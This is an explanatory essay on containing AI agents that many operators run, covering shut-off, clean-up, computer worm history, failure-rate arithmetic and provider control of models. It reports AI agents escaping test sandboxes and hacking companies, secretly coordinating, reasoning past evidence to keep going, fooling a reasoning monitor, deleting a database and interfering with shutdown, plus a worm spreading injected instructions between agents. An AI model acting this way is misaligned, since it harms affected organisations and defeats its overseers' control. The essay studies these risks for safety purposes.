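# Containing AI agents that many people run: operators, the record of computer worms, and global enforcement

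## What it means to contain software that many people run

In computer security and AI safety, containment means keeping software within limits that people set. Early writers on AI containment mostly considered a single system in one place, such as a future AI being tested in a laboratory. AI agents raise a different problem because thousands of companies, public bodies and individuals run them at the same time, often using copies of the same model, and each sets its own limits.

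An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. Two pieces of ordinary software surround the model. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to other services. The model and harness can run on different computers with different owners, and stopping either one stops the agent.

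A model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and a large enough computer can run it. The provider is the organisation that makes a model or serves it to others. The operator is whoever runs an agent and decides its permissions, and one provider may have millions of operators. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers, and operators use the model over the network. An open-weight model is one whose weights the provider has published for anyone to download.

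### One agent, three operators

Suppose a company trains a model, sells access to it as a hosted service, and publishes the weights. It also builds an agent that uses the model to read incoming mail, look up records, and write and run small programs to deal with each request.

The company runs this agent on its own servers to answer its own customers, so it is both provider and operator. An engineer who notices something odd can end the process, cancel the agent's passwords or cut the power without permission from anyone outside the company. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement "singular governance", in which one organisation governs every agent in the system and can act alone on all of them.

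When a bank runs the same agent through the hosted service, both the bank and the provider can stop it. The bank can stop the harness or withdraw the agent's access to customer accounts, and the provider can refuse the bank's requests, which leaves the harness without a model. The provider handles the model's input and output but does not see what the bank's systems do with the output. The bank can see its own systems but has no access to the model's weights. If the bank connects its harness to another provider's model, the first provider can no longer stop the agent.

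Suppose a hobbyist downloads an agent's weights and runs the agent at home. The provider can take down the download page, but the hobbyist's copy still works. Only the hobbyist can stop the agent directly. An outsider would first have to learn that the agent exists and where it runs, and then persuade or compel the hobbyist to stop it or an internet company to cut off its traffic. The agent would self-replicate if it copied its weights and supporting software to a rented server and started a second copy there. Shutting down the agent at home would then leave the second copy running.

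Reid and colleagues sort deployments into related tiers. The tier above singular governance is "federated", where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The next is "open environments", where agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. Each tier puts more of the controls out of the deploying organisation's reach. But these tiers depend on whom an agent deals with, while the three cases above depend on who holds the weights and the harness. A bank's agent on a hosted model can meet strangers' agents on the open internet and still have two working off switches. Reid and colleagues also assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in any interaction, so their framework includes the hobbyist only as part of the environment.

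### Confinement, shut-off and clean-up

Containing agents involves three tasks that fall to different people at different times. Confinement limits which files and network addresses a running agent can reach and how much money it can spend. The operator does most of this work, and does it before anything goes wrong. Shut-off means stopping running agents or ending their access to a model, and in the bank's case both the bank and the provider can do it. Clean-up means finding and removing every copy that has spread. It falls to the owners of the machines the copies have reached, who may not know they have a copy.

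The literature does not use these words consistently. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat boxing, confinement and containment as the same thing. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, distinguished three defenses against computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. Prevention meant having fewer vulnerable machines, treatment meant removing the worm and repairing the flaw it used, and containment meant only blocking traffic between infected and healthy machines.

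Moore and colleagues' term "treatment" is close to clean-up, and their account of the Code Red worm of 2001 gives a reason to consider it separately from the other tasks. Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Most owners of affected machines took sixteen days to repair the flaw, and thousands had not done so after six weeks. A central authority could in principle have installed the repair everywhere, but Moore and colleagues judged that this would require more trust and coordination among hundreds of thousands of organisations than then existed.

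All three tasks change when there are many copies. Confining a single system depends on how good its box is, while confining many copies depends mostly on the worst box and also on the number of boxes. Suppose that 10,000 operators each have a one in 10,000 chance of losing control of an agent in a given year, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them keep control is about 37%. With 100,000 equally careful operators, that chance falls to about one in 22,000. These inputs are invented, and independence is doubtful because operators who share a harness also share its bugs. Their failures would tend to cluster, with longer quiet periods in between. But the calculation shows why a standard of care that would satisfy a single laboratory may not be enough for a population of operators.

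### The worms at Xerox PARC

The first programs called "worms" were a research tool. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Shoch and Hupp had circulated an early version of the paper in 1980 as *Notes on the "Worm" programs*. They took the name from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program without destroying the network.

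The laboratory had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network, and many were idle at night. A worm was a computation spread over several of these machines, with a piece called a segment on each. The segments sent each other regular status reports. When one stopped reporting, the rest looked for an idle machine and copied the program there. Shoch and Hupp used worms to put a cartoon of the day on colleagues' screens, to make wake-up calls by telephone, and to test the network's links with as many as 120 machines at once.

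Shoch and Hupp had confined the worms in two ways. The Alto's design did not allow a running program to be controlled from outside, so a segment could only check whether a machine was idle and then request that it restart with the worm's code. The worms also contained no software for writing to a local disk, so the researchers could assure colleagues that their files were safe. Shoch and Hupp considered the users' cooperation necessary for running worms at all.

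Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines overnight and found dozens of computers crashed in the morning. When someone restarted the idle-time program on one of them, the worm loaded itself onto the machine within moments and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy had been corrupted in transit and could no longer start properly on a new machine, while segments elsewhere kept trying to replace it. Nobody could tell which machines still held live segments, and some of the machines that might have were in locked rooms.

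But they had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a packet over the network that ordered every running segment to halt, and all worm activity stopped. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building. A crashed Alto could not be restarted over the network, so someone had to go to each one.

The worm could be shut off immediately, but people had to clean up by hand, even in a single building with friendly users. The shut-off also depended on conditions specific to the laboratory, which ran the network, had written the worm, and had built the code that responded to the stop packet into every copy before any went wrong. Shoch and Hupp later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set size.

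They also worked out how a worm could grow without anyone intending it. If a cable fault separates the two segments of a worm, neither can detect that the other is still running, so each follows its repair rule and starts a replacement. Once the cable works again, there are two worms.

Two older programs on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet, come closer to clean-up by software. B. Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, which moved from one computer to the next. R. Tomlinson made a version that sometimes also copied itself. A companion program, Reaper, travelled through the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

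### One powerful AI and one keeper

Writing on AI confinement began with a different case, in which one team tries to contain a single, highly capable machine. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined various methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

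Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, turned the question into an engineering one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. Its developers would have to test it, and a capable enough system might interfere with the test, so that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". They proposed a container, a layer of software around the system, and listed what it must do:

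- block every channel of communication that the developers did not intend, including radio interference and leftover data on disks;
- keep the system from altering its own logs;
- run checks that halt the system if it misbehaves, and that it can neither remove nor study in detail;
- let researchers repeat a test exactly;
- return the hardware to a clean state afterwards;
- stop tests that share hardware from passing information to one another.

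They also graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. An off-button within easy reach is "light". Limiting the system's output to a few multiple-choice answers is "heavy", because it makes the system much less useful. They thought the heavy measures in earlier proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. This is a point about incentives, but they concluded from it only that containers need to be less burdensome.

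No existing tool met the full list. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that critical flaws had come to light within the previous two years in every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at (software that walls one program off from the rest of a computer). They said their guidelines were mainly for testing AGI in a laboratory, where the team can physically disconnect the machine from the internet. They agreed with critics that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety" but defended it as a way to test systems until developers had something better.

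All this work assumes that whoever runs the system wants to contain it. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala (2016) observed that one cautious group's success may do little good if another group later builds an AI and deliberately releases it. He gave economic advantage and competitive pressure as motives, since a business may run better with a capable AI in charge and its rivals have the same incentive. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) added the case of creators who put an AI in control of a major corporation. An AI in that position has no need to escape. In *AI risk model* (2016), he had also doubted that a single research group could stay far ahead for long in such a competitive field.

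The container research can still achieve its aim, which was to make one laboratory's tests safe. But even a perfect container would not settle what happens among operators who never install one.

### The pessimistic argument

Sotala's objection supplies the first step of a longer argument that containment will fail once many parties run capable agents. It has five premises.

1. Among many operators, some will fail to confine their agents or will choose not to. The evidence has to come from how operators actually set up and supervise agents, and from what they gain by granting wider permissions.
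2. Nobody can centrally shut off copies that are beyond the provider's reach. This depends on who holds weights, and on what a provider can still do about a model after releasing it or losing it to theft.
3. One uncontained agent can spread or do serious harm before anyone responds. This is a claim about speed, and it needs measurements of what agents can do as well as of how fast defenders react.
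4. Clean-up is never complete. Past campaigns against worms are the nearest evidence, so its weight depends on how far agents resemble worms.
5. No authority can make every operator and every state comply. Here the evidence is legal and political, and concerns what inspectors could observe and what penalties governments would accept.

Each premise after the first rules out a remedy. If a provider could halt every copy of its model, one careless operator would matter much less. If agents spread slowly, local defenders would have time to act. If clean-up could be complete, the damage would at least end. An authority with power over every operator could impose confinement beforehand, which would directly undercut the first premise.

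Some terms in the premises also need definitions before anyone can test the premises. "Never complete" may mean that a few inert copies survive on forgotten disks or that working copies keep spreading, and only the working copies threaten anybody. "Serious harm" could be one company's lost data or damage to a national power grid. "Every operator" sets a standard that no law meets, so the fifth premise supports the argument only if a small number of holdouts is enough to cause the harm in the third.

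## Why some operators will fail to contain their agents

Part of the case for the first premise, that some operators will fail to confine their agents or will choose not to, is arithmetic. The earlier example of 10,000 operators follows from a general formula. Let p be the chance that one operator loses control of an agent in a given year, and let N be the number of operators. Each operator keeps control with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, so that one operator's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, all N operators keep control with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

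1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1% and N = 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 99.995%. A single operator would fail once every thousand years on average, but 10,000 of them would have an average of ten failures a year (N × p). Keeping the chance of any failure below 1% would require a p of about one in a million, a thousand times lower.

Even a standard of 0.1% a year is hard for an operator who uses agents heavily to meet, because the same formula applies to the operator's separate tasks. If an operator runs 1,000 tasks a year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a loss of control, the operator's yearly p is about 0.1%.

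Operators also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 never fail, while the other 100 each have a 10% chance of failing. The average p is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.997%. More care among the 9,900 would make no difference, so a rule that mostly affects careful operators would achieve little.

### Shared flaws

The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that operators fail independently. At the opposite extreme, all 10,000 operators depend on one piece of software, and a flaw in it has a 0.1% chance each year of making them all fail. The expected number of failures is still ten a year, but on average nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and all 10,000 operators fail together in the remaining year. Between the extremes, the operators might be split among ten pieces of software, each with its own flaw.

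| 10,000 operators | Expected failures a year | Chance of any failure in a year | Operators who fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 10 | 99.995% | 1 |
| Ten groups, one flaw in each | 10 | about 1% | 1,000 |
| One flaw common to all | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

Shared models and default settings push real operators towards the bottom of the table, because operators who run the same model share its weaknesses and those who keep the same defaults leave the same openings. But operators also add their own tools, passwords and permissions, and they can make a separate mistake with each one. 0.1% is probably too low for a flaw that thousands of installations share, because attackers have more reason to look for it than for a flaw in one company's private setup. A realistic population would therefore have a steady number of small failures and an occasional very large one.

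These figures include all failures, most of which would do little damage. If q is the chance that a failure leads to serious harm, then replacing p with p × q in the formula gives the chance of serious harm. With p and q both at 0.1%, the chance of serious harm somewhere among 10,000 independent operators is about 1% a year. Operators could reach that level with far from perfect confinement, as long as q stayed low. Comments by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, suggest that q may not stay low. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, he said that the incidents so far "aren't that major" because the systems are not that powerful yet, but that incidents in the next few years could be major.

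### The laboratory incidents of 2026

Several of the world's best-resourced operators lost control of agents in 2026. The largest case began at OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but in July they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

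OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and transcripts on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, and that their data missed a small part of the activity.

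The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some of the 198 had no solution, which the test's developers had not intended. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. An operator can start such a chain of events by giving an agent an impossible task, which is an easy mistake to make.

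OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

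OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, the model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

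The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August and reported in a later assessment. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. All four incidents, seven runs in total, took place in test environments that one outside partner had built and that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The error is a small example of a shared flaw. Four different models failed in the environments it affected, and without it there would probably have been no incidents.

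A congressional letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, notes that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for even longer. An operator that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, could have had the same kind of failure without knowing, so there may have been more incidents than the public record shows.

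Less is public about incidents at two other companies. According to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*, Meta disclosed that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test of its cybersecurity capabilities.

If each of these four companies had an independent 0.1% chance of a failure in a year, the chance of all four failing in the same year would be one in a trillion. Either the chance for each was much higher than 0.1%, or the failures had common causes, and probably both were true. All four companies were building similar agents and testing them on similar tasks.

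### From the laboratory to ordinary operators

These rates do not apply directly to a bank or a hobbyist. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents had instructions to attack computers, and to measure what the models could do, both companies had switched off safeguards that their released products have. Anthropic later tested the missing safeguards and found that the filters on one released model would have blocked all three of the company's main incidents, and that those in a coding product would have blocked two. An ordinary customer of a hosted model therefore starts with protection that the test runs lacked.

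Someone who runs an open-weight model does not automatically get the provider's filters. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. The laboratories also had security staff and detailed logs, which a small company may not have.

Incidents outside the largest laboratories are older and less dramatic. Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3.ai, described one in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). In 2019 his co-founder ran a prototype agent at home, and because of a misconfigured firewall it moved beyond his network and began scanning other systems. Antani told the story to argue that practitioners have known about such breakouts for years and find the laboratories' alarm exaggerated. But it is also evidence that even specialists in attacking networks can misconfigure a firewall.

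An agent with too many permissions can cause harm without escaping. Security Magazine reported that an AI coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the company's database. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo told the magazine that the agent appeared to have the same permissions as a senior human administrator. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. This small number can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the database can include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many agents were running.

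### Self-hosted agents and unused isolation

OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer, with access to files, a web browser and messaging services. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) cites project data from April 2026 that put the number of active installations above 40,000. Each installation's owner is its operator.

Zhang and colleagues built a worm that spreads among OpenClaw agents through the messages and add-ons they exchange. The worm copies instructions from agent to agent but not the model weights, which agents also copy in the self-replication experiments. In 2,250 trials on a private network with five AI models, it succeeded 63% of the time, and in one experiment it passed along a chain of up to five agents. Some models blocked certain versions of the attack, but attacks through add-ons worked on all five models, with a combined success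 rate of 82%.

The 63% is the chance that the attack works once it reaches an agent with default settings, averaged over the models and attack types that Zhang and colleagues chose. To get a yearly p from it, one would also need to know how often such attacks reach real agents.

OpenClaw has a built-in sandbox that stopped the worm completely when switched on. But when Zhang and colleagues examined configurations that users had made public, they found the effective controls enabled in none of them, or almost none (the paper gives both descriptions). Public configurations may not be typical, since a cautious user is less likely to publish one. Even so, the fact that hardly anyone in the sample used a free and fully effective defence is strong evidence about how operators behave, and it is the more important result for the first premise.

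Default settings explain much of the failure to contain agents. OpenClaw by default carries out whatever action the model chooses, and users have to set up any further approval or isolation themselves. A sandbox also restricts what an agent can do on its owner's machine, and people often run an agent so that it can act there. Zhang and colleagues report that users commonly write instructions such as "default to action, not permission" into their agents' files.

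An adapted version of the attack had a similar infection rate in Hermes Agent, a separate program with its own code and extra security features. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from how such agents are designed, in particular from a model that treats messages from strangers much like instructions from its owner. If so, several products share the flaw, and operators who avoid OpenClaw's code may still be running agents that have it.

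### Operators who refuse limits

Some operators want their agents to do harm. ITWeb relays Anthropic's account of a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents automatically modified and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it. Such an operator controls its agents well in the sense that they do what it wants, but it has no interest in confining them to systems they have permission to use. In the formula, this operator's p is 1, so the chance of at least one failure is 100% however careful everyone else is.

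Other operators accept looser limits under the competitive pressure Sotala described, since an agent that never waits for approval gets work done faster. Discussing PocketOS, Gallagher observed that organisations are taking risky trade-offs with AI. Operators under this pressure might accept a stricter limit if their competitors had to accept it too.

Guidance for organisations does little about operators who refuse to follow it. Reid and colleagues, for instance, leave out cases in which a person fails to follow the governance rules they agreed to. That is reasonable for a manual aimed at companies that want to deploy agents safely, but containment also has to deal with people who don't follow the rules.

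### How far better engineering would help

Critics of the AI companies see the 2026 incidents as ordinary engineering failures. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She argued that describing the models as autonomous lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said on PBS that security companies were calling OpenAI's lapse "amateur hour". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent cheated to do what OpenAI asked, and so had not run amok. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the public depends on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what is happening, and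 called for "tougher controls and oversight".

Anthropic's incidents fit Khlaaf's description well. The models did not have to break out of anything, and Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. The company listed checks that could have caught the problem, such as testing for internet access before each evaluation and watching the logs during it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

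OpenAI's case fits less well. Its agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and they regained internet access within days of a repair. Physically disconnecting the test machines, as an open letter from scientists recommended in October, would still have stopped them. But OpenAI had connected the machines to an internal server so that the agents could install software, and many useful agents need some such connection. Ordinary operators usually deploy agents to reach email, records or the web.

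In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later concluded that the models' behavior was also part of the explanation, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When Anthropic restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the original run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for real systems.

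Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the researchers who investigated the OpenAI incident, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look harder for holes if their motivations stay the same. On this view, p rises with each generation of models unless the sandbox or the model's behaviour also improves.

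The engineering explanation is consistent with the first premise, which is only that some operators will fail. If basic precautions would have prevented the incidents and companies with large security teams still left them out, less experienced operators will too. The explanation also suggests a remedy, since software makers could build in the precautions so that agents are confined by default.

Secure defaults would greatly reduce the number of failures. Suppose again that 10,000 independent operators each have a 0.1% chance of failure per year. A new default removes the risk for the 9,000 who keep it, while the 1,000 who switch it off keep the old risk. The expected number of failures falls from ten a year to one, but the chance of at least one failure only falls from 99.995% to about 63%. To bring that chance under 1%, no more than ten of the 10,000 operators could switch the default off.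 The real result would probably be worse, since people who switch off isolation tend to want agents with wide permissions, which likely makes their risk higher than average.

If better defaults cut failures from ten a year to one, that would be a large improvement as long as each failure stayed small and local. But if a single escaped agent could spread widely, even the one remaining failure would be a serious problem, and better defaults would mainly delay it.

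Defaults also create a new risk: if all operators rely on the same sandbox, a flaw in it exposes all of them (the bottom row of the table). A second layer of defence helps if the layers fail independently. Two layers that each fail 0.1% of the time would then fail together one time in a million, which is exactly the level that 10,000 operators need. Real layers are often less independent than they look. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

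After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, to check it before each evaluation, and to stop any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic can ask this because these organisations need its permission to use the models. The OpenClaw project could ship its next version with the sandbox switched on, but its users run the software on their own machines and could switch the sandbox off.

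## How a provider can shut agents off, and where that power ends

Anthropic holds the weights of its models, so it can also stop an agent that a customer has failed to confine. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that nobody has this power over copies of a model outside the provider's control. That is close to true by definition, so the premise matters only if a large share of capable agents run on such copies.

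### The links in a hosted agent

Suppose the bank's agent answers customers' mail and sends a weekly report to an outside credit agency, using a hosted model that the bank reaches through an account with the provider. The provider can stop every agent that depends on the account by closing it. But the bank may also buy the same model through a reseller, so a complete shut-off has to cover resellers too. Anthropic's models, for instance, are available on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

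The account comes with access keys, secret strings that the harness sends with each request. Either the bank or the provider can cancel a key. Doing so stops only one agent if the bank gave each agent its own key, but if forty agents share a key, it stops all forty.

The harness uses the key to make model calls, each of which sends text to the model and returns its answer. The provider can refuse a single call, and often uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to decide when to do so. A refused call does not necessarily stop the agent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

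Once the answer reaches the harness, only the bank can block what the agent does on the bank's machines. The credit agency can cancel the login the agent uses to send reports, but the agency may not know that an agent is using that login, since the bank's staff may use it too.

If the provider closes the account on a Friday, the agent makes no new decisions, but any passwords it saved still work until the bank or the credit agency cancels them. If the agent scheduled a job to send the weekly report, the report still goes out on Monday, because the job is ordinary software that doesn't need a model. Programs that an agent has already released also keep running. For example, withdrawing the model would not have removed the malicious software that one of Anthropic's models published during a test.

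The harness also remains, and the bank can often connect it to another model by changing a few settings. Some systems switch automatically when a model stops responding. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check their routing and fallback settings for systems that still pointed to those models. Operators have plausible replacements, some with open weights. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

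A thorough shut-off therefore requires the provider, the operator and the outside services to act together. Cutting off the model first makes sense, because an agent with a working model could create new logins while people cancel the old ones.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

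Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

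Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the controls on Mythos 5. About 100 organisations got the model back, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then the company had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

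The suspension shows that central shut-off can work. After receiving a single letter, the provider ended access in every country to two of the most capable models within about a day, and no operator had to cooperate. The conditions were favourable, because the provider obeyed and the weights were on computers that it or its partners controlled. The suspension also tested only the withdrawal of models, so an agent whose harness switched to Opus 4.8 could have kept working throughout.

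The shut-off was broad because the order defined its target by nationality, which Anthropic could not check. The June 26 exemption named organisations instead, so Anthropic could restore their access while keeping everyone else out. An order to close particular accounts would also have been narrow, but a government worried about a weakness in the model itself cannot list in advance the accounts that will exploit it.

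Such a broad shut-off also harms defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among customers in both industries. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every other model it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. But if the result is right, attackers could have used other models to produce the same exploit throughout the suspension.

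Officials can also be slower to shut off a model when doing so would cause a lot of disruption. An official who can only stop a model for everyone will probably want strong evidence before acting, and an escaped agent could use that time to spread.

The government's legal power to order the shut-off was less certain than the provider's technical ability to carry it out. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument about AI models, since users receive only answers and not the weights. The government could reply that users can train a rival model on large numbers of answers, a process called distillation. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew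 the controls.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A provider has little control over a model after publishing its weights, as a US government test of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI sent no requests to Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not have stopped the test by closing an account or refusing model calls.

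If Z.ai had asked Hugging Face to remove the file, CAISI's copy would have kept working, and anyone else with a copy could have published it again. If each person who has downloaded a model has an independent 1% chance of reposting it after its removal, the chance that at least one person reposts it is about 10% with ten downloads and 99.996% with 1,000. Removal can therefore work in the first minutes after an accidental release, but for a popular model it mostly makes the file harder to find.

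A model file is harder to trace once people modify it. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight with less precision. It performs about as well as the full-precision version, but a search for exact copies of the original file would miss it. Users also retrain open models, and each retrained model is a new file that others can copy. Stolen weights would be just as hard to recall, though the thief might keep the only outside copy and hide it.

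Other companies can still stop some of these agents. Many operators use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can close accounts just as Anthropic can. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, and a cloud company that rents such processors to an operator can end the rental. But operators can move to another host or run smaller models on their own computers. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year. Such a model could also power a worm that runs on single-processor machines.

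### How far open models lag behind

The most capable models are mostly hosted, so their providers can shut them off. This protection lasts until an open-weight model can do the same things.

Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favors open models when scores are close, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch says the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not release all their best models. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost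 a factor of two.

For containment, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the general average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises in which they attacked simulated networks. One exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI published the results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the network attacks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such exercises.

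| Measurement | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed by its tests. Epoch uses different tests, so its October figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

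If open models lag by L months and the provider withdraws its model d months after releasing it, the shut-off keeps the ability out of general reach for roughly L − d months. The June order came three days after release. If the government had made it permanent, and open models had stayed four to seven months behind, a comparable open model would have appeared between October 2026 and January 2027. With the same lag, a shut-off six months after release would keep the ability out of general reach for a month at most.

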